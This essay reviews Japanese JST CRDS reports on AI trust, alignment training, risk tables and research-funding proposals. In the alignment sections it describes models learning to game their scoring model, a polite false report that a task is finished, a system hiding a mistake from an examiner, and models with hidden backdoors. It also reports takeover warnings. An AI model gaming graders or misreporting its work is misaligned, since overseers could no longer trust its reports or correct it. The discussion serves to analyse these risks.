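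These checks help because each draws on something other than the voice, and none requires software that can recognise a fake one. CRDS likewise recommended checking from several angles instead of relying on one piece of evidence. A second piece may not be enough if the fraudster controls that too. In 2025 CRDS reported a fraud in which someone used a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation, to pose as a company's chief financial officer. The loss was about 3.8 billion yen, more than 100 times the loss in the British case.

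The British case also shows a difficulty with CRDS's definition. The problem there was that the executive trusted the caller, so the aim should be well-founded trust rather than just more trust. CRDS's research programme is better than its definition on this point, because it focuses on what people can base their trust on, such as records that nobody can alter and ways to trace where information came from.

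CRDS considered predictability the main difficulty with AI systems. A company may know who made a model and find its factual answers accurate, but not know how it will handle an unfamiliar task. The other two aspects still matter, because users cannot always be sure what they are dealing with. Fukushima's *情報技術の3つのトレンドと生成AIのインパクト* (2023), a set of slides for a CRDS seminar, warns of models with hidden backdoors, models built to spread propaganda, and models whose makers falsely claim to have taken proper care.

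### Seventeen concerns about generative AI

In July 2023 JST CRDS published a table of 17 concerns about generative AI, compiled from two earlier publications. CRDS did not rank or group them, but they fall roughly into five groups:

| Group | Concerns |
|---|---|
| What a model produces | Convincing falsehoods, harmful content, stronger social bias |
| What people may use it for | Disinformation and propaganda, the spread of weapons, cyberattacks |
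| How companies build and run it | Leaks of private or confidential data, undisclosed training data, exploitation of workers who filter harmful material, breach of copyright, electricity use |
| What it does to society | Replacement of workers, a race between developers, overdependence on AI, an internet filled with AI-made material |
| How it behaves | Dangerous behaviour that nobody can predict, harm when combined with other systems |

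The table is broad and includes matters that are easy to forget, such as the working conditions of people who clean up training data. The possibility that people lose control of an AI system appears only as unpredictable behaviour, in one line out of 17. The table has no entry for a model that misleads the people supervising it. "Convincing falsehoods" does not cover this, because a model can produce a falsehood without aiming to deceive. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, have no entry of their own either.

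CRDS knew that some people had larger fears, because just before the table it described the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to developing models larger than GPT-4. The table's emphasis was reasonable at a time when most people knew generative AI as something that answered questions or made pictures.

### How CRDS explained alignment

Alignment means getting AI to behave as humans intend and in line with human values. JST CRDS counted it among the technical reasons for ChatGPT's success, which it contrasted with Tay's failure. ChatGPT's developers removed unsuitable material from the training data, tuned the model with human feedback, and blocked answers that contained sexual, violent or hateful language.

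The tuning had three steps in ChatGPT's case:

1. Developers train the model further on pairs of prompts and desirable answers.
2. People compare answers, and developers use their choices to train a separate scoring model. Its score is meant to combine truthfulness, harmlessness and usefulness.
3. The main model answers a large number of prompts, the scoring model grades the answers, and training adjusts the main model to earn higher scores.

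The scoring model is there because people could not grade so many answers themselves.

CRDS did not expect this to be enough. It proposed three lines of response to the risks of generative AI. The first concerned the ethics of the model itself and included alignment techniques and better explanations. Another concerned the quality of applications, because developers were now building software by writing instructions to a model in ordinary language. CRDS regarded this as a further change in how people make software and thought it would probably need its own engineering methods.

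The remaining line of research concerned a society in which people live alongside autonomous AI. CRDS argued that nobody can completely guarantee an AI system's accuracy or behaviour, that detailed control gets harder as systems become more autonomous, and that some people will misuse them. It therefore wanted research on the rules under which people and AI agents interact, and on how trust forms between them. In 2023, then, CRDS included agents in its response, though not in its table of concerns. Fukushima's slides put all three lines under the heading "AI alignment research", a much wider use of the term than training a model to give acceptable answers.

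### The account of alignment in late 2026

CRDS described the training steps correctly, but two pieces of evidence from late 2026 suggest that the steps are less dependable than CRDS made them sound.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk that AI would take over within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in "'Sock puppets'" (November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

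The weak point is the scoring model. CRDS described its score as covering truthfulness, harmlessness and usefulness, but the model learns which answers people preferred. If the people comparing answers cannot check a claim, a false answer that looks right may score as well as a true one, and training will then reinforce it. This concern follows from how the training works, so it doesn't depend on Christiano's forecast of a takeover, which is one expert's judgement and could easily be wrong.

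The other piece of evidence comes from Anthropic, a leading developer. Jack Lindsey wrote "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) for the company's team that studies the inner workings of models. According to Lindsey, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This deserves considerable weight because a developer is describing the limits of its own methods.

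The problem is also familiar, since CRDS warned in 2020 that deep learning was unreliable outside its training data. That warning is relevant to alignment training, which is a form of learning from examples. CRDS did not make this connection when it explained alignment in 2023, but its general warning that nobody can guarantee an AI system's behaviour covers this case.

The other two measures offer limited protection here. Removing offensive text from the training data does not stop a model from learning to please its graders, and a filter for hateful language will not catch a polite but false report that a task is finished. Both measures work much better against failures like those of the chatbot Tay, which were plain to everyone who read them, than against failures that look like success. The late-2026 evidence therefore supports CRDS's view that training the model is only part of the answer,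 but weakens its account of what that training achieves.

### From ethics to threats

In its 2025 report, JST CRDS renamed this line of work "dealing with AI risks". It still called the research "trustworthy AI", but explained that the reason for it had shifted from ethics and social principles to risks and threats. In its diagram of research topics, CRDS changed "AI alignment research" to "research on dealing with AI risks". It saw a similar shift in international politics. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries put more weight on unforeseen dangers, disinformation and cooperation on safety than on the ethics that had dominated earlier statements of principle.

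The new table of risks is better organised than the one from 2023. It has separate categories for problems in building a model, deliberate misuse, mistaken use, wider effects on society, and loss of control. The mistaken use category is a helpful addition because it covers people who mean no harm but rely on AI too much. CRDS also added real incidents. A court ordered a lawyer to pay about 720,000 yen for citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and an airline had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service AI had made up. A mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on its product, killed himself.

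CRDS changed its account of alignment less. It added newer tuning methods and the practice of giving a model outside documents to use when answering, but it still described alignment as selecting data, tuning the model and controlling the conversation. Elsewhere in the report, however, CRDS wrote that people cannot necessarily believe that a foundation model acts with the same values and aims as they do.

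Loss of control now has its own row, which lists unsuitable sub-goals and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). CRDS also discussed the fear that AI could destroy humanity, which it observed was strong in Europe and America but weak in Japan. As evidence it cited the 2023 open letter, which by then had over 30,000 signatures, and a survey in which 42% of 119 chief executives said AI might be able to destroy humanity within five to ten years. The letter and survey show that many people are worried, but not whether the worry is justified. The table of incidents includes frauds and invented court cases, but no example of lost control.

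The table of risks covers people using AI to deceive, through fakes and fraudulent emails, but not a model deceiving its developers. The closest entry, on sub-goals, needs more explanation than CRDS gave it there. A system that receives an aim from a person may still choose harmful steps towards it, even if, as CRDS held, current models do not form their own aims. For example, a system told to pass a test might hide a mistake from the examiner.

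This matters most for agents, which CRDS's overview lists among the ways to extend what foundation models can do. A person who uses an agent sets the task but lets the agent choose the steps, and may never look at most of them.

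## What the reports asked of the government and what followed

CRDS's proposals also cover who should do the research, with what equipment and by when. In 2020 CRDS wanted a new research programme with a timetable. By 2024 it thought Japan also had to change how it organised AI research.

### The requests of March 2020

JST CRDS said the United States and China were investing in AI on an overwhelming scale. American internet companies also had an advantage in data, because they could learn from what people did on their services. CRDS thought Japan could compete better with data from the physical world, such as factory work, and with AI of unusually high quality and reliability. In its AI Strategy 2019, the government had already identified both as strengths to build on.

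CRDS argued that a new generation of AI would open a new area of competition in which neither of the two leaders was ahead yet. Japan had a record in brain science and developmental robotics, in which researchers study how minds develop by building robots that learn somewhat as infants do. CRDS added that Japanese people tend to see robots as friends, while people abroad often see them as tools or even enemies, and that this difference might lead to a distinctively Japanese technology.

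The research record gives reasonable grounds for hope, but the point about attitudes is speculative. The head start was also less secure than it seems. CRDS reported that Yoshua Bengio had presented much the same goal at a conference with more than 12,000 participants, and it expected competition to intensify quickly as a result.

CRDS wanted the work to begin soon, through JST's funding for basic research, which includes CREST, a programme for teams of researchers. A broad range of researchers would explore the field first, and three national AI centres would then help to develop the most promising work. The centres were at RIKEN, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT).

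CRDS wanted research on particular functions, such as learning without labelled data, to reach practical use in about three to five years, even if it only partly solved a problem. Companies already needed such improvements. Research on the principles of intelligence would take ten years.

CRDS was also concerned that companies and universities were concentrating on deep learning, companies because it performed well and their rivals used it, and universities because it was easy to start on and produced papers. CRDS said senior researchers already saw the need for something else, so the government should use grants to attract younger ones. It also recommended supporting people who could design whole systems as well as academic specialists.

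### Experience data and shared computers

The most original request was for "experience data", meaning records of sequences of actions in the real world. The records would cover what a person or robot sensed, said and did, and how the surroundings changed. A record of a nurse helping a patient out of bed, for example, might include the nurse's movements and words, the patient's reactions and the position of the bed.

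JST CRDS reported that almost nobody in the world had begun to build such records on a large scale. It proposed that companies, universities and the government build them together in manufacturing, robotics, education and medicine. It also suggested launching new remote interactive services, partly to collect research data, since existing services might not record what researchers needed.

This was a good forecast of what robotics would need, but the opportunity did not last. In October 2023 Google DeepMind and partners announced Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of robot data involving 33 research institutions. According to JST CRDS, it covered 22 types of robot, 527 skills and a million episodes. In 2024 CRDS was still asking how Japan should gather such data. It suggested automated factories and laboratories, broadcasting archives, and records of what people do in games and virtual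 worlds as sources.

CRDS asked the government to keep expanding public computing systems and let researchers share them, because universities could no longer afford the computers that leading research required. It named AIST's ABCI and RIKEN's Fugaku and RAIDEN.

### The case for Japanese models

ChatGPT made the question of dependence more urgent. Japan soon accounted for the third-largest share of visits to OpenAI's website, after the United States and India. Most Japanese developers were building on models that belonged to large American companies, which they reached over the internet through an application programming interface (API). In July 2023 JST CRDS identified four risks in this arrangement, besides the continuing cost of the fees:

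- **Economic security:** the country would rely on foreign suppliers for a technology used throughout the economy.
- **Scientific competitiveness:** research in many fields would come to depend on the same suppliers.
- **Basic AI research:** people can build applications through an API, but they are badly placed to study how the model works.
- **Values and culture:** whoever chooses the training data and decides which answers are good makes judgements that reflect a country's values, and Japan would be leaving these to others.

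These are good reasons to want some independence, but they require different kinds of access and control. A Japanese company could reduce the first risk by running a foreign model on its own computers, if the developer has released the model for download. Researchers who want to know how a model came to behave as it does also need its training data. Control over a model's values requires a say in both its training data and its later tuning. The public might not have that say even if the model is made in Japan, because a private company may make all the choices.

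Openly released models therefore weaken the case for building everything in Japan. JST CRDS reported that Meta's Llama models, which developers can download and adapt, were one reason so many Japanese companies entered the field in 2023. A model adapted from Llama is easier to keep running than a service that its owner can withdraw, but Meta's choice of training data still affects it.

### Eight problems and three measures

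In the same 2023 report, JST CRDS mapped the work on foundation models as eight problems. The map runs from practical to academic work in one direction, and from shared foundations to particular applications in the other. In March 2024 CRDS used almost the same map to show where it thought long-term basic research was most needed:

| Problem | What it includes | CRDS's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
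| Building foundation models | Computers, fast processing, collecting and selecting data | Already active |
| Operating them | Updates, a workable business model, safeguards against hidden propaganda | Already active |
| Extending them | Links to search engines, mathematics programs and other tools | Already active |
| Applications through an API | Products built on existing models | Already active |
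| Problems in use | Copyright, rights over a person's likeness, identifying AI-made material | Already active |
| Models for particular fields | Adapting a model, or training a new one, on specialist data | Needs basic research, especially for science |
| Alignment and AI risk | Keeping models in line with human values and society | Needs basic research |
| Next-generation models | Explaining today's models and finding new designs | Needs basic research |

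The reports include science because the methods behind language models also work on other sequences, such as the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. Researchers can train a model on many proteins and use it to make predictions about them. JST CRDS hoped to combine such models with laboratory robots, so that AI would suggest hypotheses and robots would test many of them quickly. It expected weak logic and clumsy physical action to hold this back, which gave it a practical reason to improve both.

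The 2023 report grouped the government's options into three linked measures: encouraging the use of foundation models, funding basic research on their successors, and building and running the models and technology that support both. CRDS gave a fuller explanation of the links in 2024, saying that income from using AI would help pay for research, and the results would make AI more useful. It expected industry to lead on use, and universities and corporate laboratories on basic research with public support. It thought Japan was behind American companies in the supporting models and infrastructure and would find it hard to overtake them.

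### A new way to organise research

In its March 2024 proposal, JST CRDS called for Japan to do more than catch up in AI. It wrote that Japan should own the AI it needs for its social problems, such as a shrinking workforce, but should not try to compete with the big foreign companies. It still hoped that early work on the next kind of model would give Japan a chance to lead later.

CRDS thought Japan had fallen behind largely because it had not adapted to three changes in AI research. The work now needed huge computers, large datasets and big teams that included engineers and managers. Important results appeared within weeks of each other. And the leading companies increasingly kept their findings secret, so others could not build on them.

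CRDS proposed a network of universities, national institutes and corporate laboratories that would share computers, models and data. A central organisation would connect the projects, coordinate with government strategy and represent Japan in international discussions. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences would join projects from the start and lead some of them, instead of checking the ethics at the end. CRDS also wanted better pay and career prospects for researchers, and more help for the few people who represented Japan in international talks on AI rules.

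Sharing data is the hardest part of this plan. CRDS recognised that an institution that has paid to collect good data has little reason to give it to a rival. It suggested rewarding institutions for what they contribute but did not specify how. The network could easily end up only holding meetings, with its members keeping their best data to themselves.

CRDS did not ask for a particular sum, but it cited foreign examples, including Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which had an annual budget of £52.5 million, or about 9.5 billion yen. CRDS also estimated that the computing for a single training run of a leading model cost several billion yen. The institute's entire annual budget would have paid for a handful of such runs at most. This supports CRDS's view that an ordinary research institute could not compete on scale, and it shows how much an open-ended request for more computing might cost.

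The 2024 proposal also has no timetable like the one from 2020. CRDS wanted funders to adjust their goals as the technology changed, and to concentrate the money on one approach if it proved especially promising.

### Japan's models in early 2024

Japanese developers were then building mostly mid-sized models that followed foreign ones. JST CRDS gave these examples:

- The internet company LINE and its South Korean partner NAVER started early and had a model with 82 billion parameters in 2022.
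- NICT released a model with 40 billion parameters in July 2023.
- LLM-jp, a group of more than 700 people led by the National Institute of Informatics, released one with 13 billion in October 2023.
- Two laboratories at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, working with AIST, released one with 70 billion in December 2023.

LLM-jp was also working on a model about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Measured by model size, Japan's public research was more than three years behind. But size is only a rough guide. CRDS noted that China had built a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, yet Chinese models had attracted less attention for their performance than the best American ones.

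LLM-jp's way of working may matter more than the size of its models. It aims to find out how language models work and to publish its data, tools and discussions, including its failures. This partly addresses the concern about basic research, because its members can study the whole process of building a model as well as the answers it produces.

### From proposals to programmes

CRDS had close contact with officials while it prepared the 2024 proposal. It lists presentations to an education ministry subcommittee on basic research in June 2023 and to the ministry's committee on information in January 2024. Officials from the education ministry, the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry also attended its workshops in November and December 2023. CRDS wrote that policymakers were already using its July 2023 report.

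The clearest contribution listed is CRDS's help in preparing the ministry's provisional guidelines on generative AI in schools, published in July 2023. This work had little to do with research funding. The presentations show that officials heard CRDS's advice, but not what they did with it.

The programmes themselves are harder to trace to CRDS. In the 2020 financial year, a CREST programme on trusted AI systems added a project to counter false information online. Its researchers later worked through a new centre at the National Institute of Informatics, which released a program that detects faked videos of faces. The subject fits CRDS's 2018 proposals on reliable AI and on helping people make decisions. However, the Japanese government and many others had adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, so the ministry had other reasons to fund such work.

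Support for large models came from elsewhere. In February 2024 the industry ministry launched GENIAC, which provides developers with computing and helps them find data and customers. The first group it chose included the start-up Sakana AI, the University of Tokyo and the organisation behind LLM-jp. LLM-jp had also won time on ABCI in September 2023. By then, public computers were supporting the kind of research CRDS had wanted them for, though on foundation models rather than the integrated AI proposed in 2020.

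For 2025, the education ministry set research objectives on intelligent systems that adapt to their surroundings and on coexistence between people and AI. A CREST programme on coexistence, led by Kiyoshi Izumi, followed. Both objectives resemble parts of the 2024 proposal. The timing is consistent with CRDS having influenced them, but the themes were already common by then, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of influence.

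### A different route or more computing

The best argument for CRDS's strategy is that public money does the most good where companies are not already spending. Japan could not match the American companies' budgets, and another mid-sized language model would add little to what people could already download. A design that needed far less data and electricity would be very valuable, even if the chance of finding one was small.

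The main objection is that scaling up models kept improving AI, even in much of the reasoning that CRDS had expected to come from a new design. CRDS expected a new generation of AI to change the terms of competition, and foundation models did, but they made money and computing even more important. A government that devoted all its AI research to new principles in 2020 would have missed the most important development of the following years.

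Companies abroad could use a discovery made in Japan. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. If a Japanese university published a better design, the companies with the most computing power could probably exploit it first. Japan would need its own engineers and large computers to benefit fully.

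DeepSeek's low-cost models showed that a latecomer could catch up without matching the leaders' budgets, and CRDS was probably too pessimistic about this in 2024. But DeepSeek caught up by making the existing kind of model more efficient, which is closer to the follow-on work that CRDS left to others than to a search for new principles.

The request for shared computing is the strongest, because it is useful whichever side is right. Researchers need it to train competitive models, study how those models work and test whether new designs still perform well when scaled up. The case for centring the strategy on new principles is weaker, though research on them remains a reasonable use of part of the budget.

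CRDS also had an institutional interest in the outcome. It describes itself as neutral, but it belongs to JST, and in 2020 it recommended that JST's own programmes fund the research. Many of the experts it consulted worked in the fields that would receive the money. JST is an obvious funder of basic research and these experts knew the subject, so their involvement doesn't make the advice wrong. But it does mean the process was better suited to finding promising research than to judging whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

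Outside reviewers and agreed dates for results would help correct for this. The 2020 proposal at least had dates, but CRDS left them out in 2024. That made the plan easier to adapt to a fast-moving field, but also made it harder to tell whether the plan was failing.
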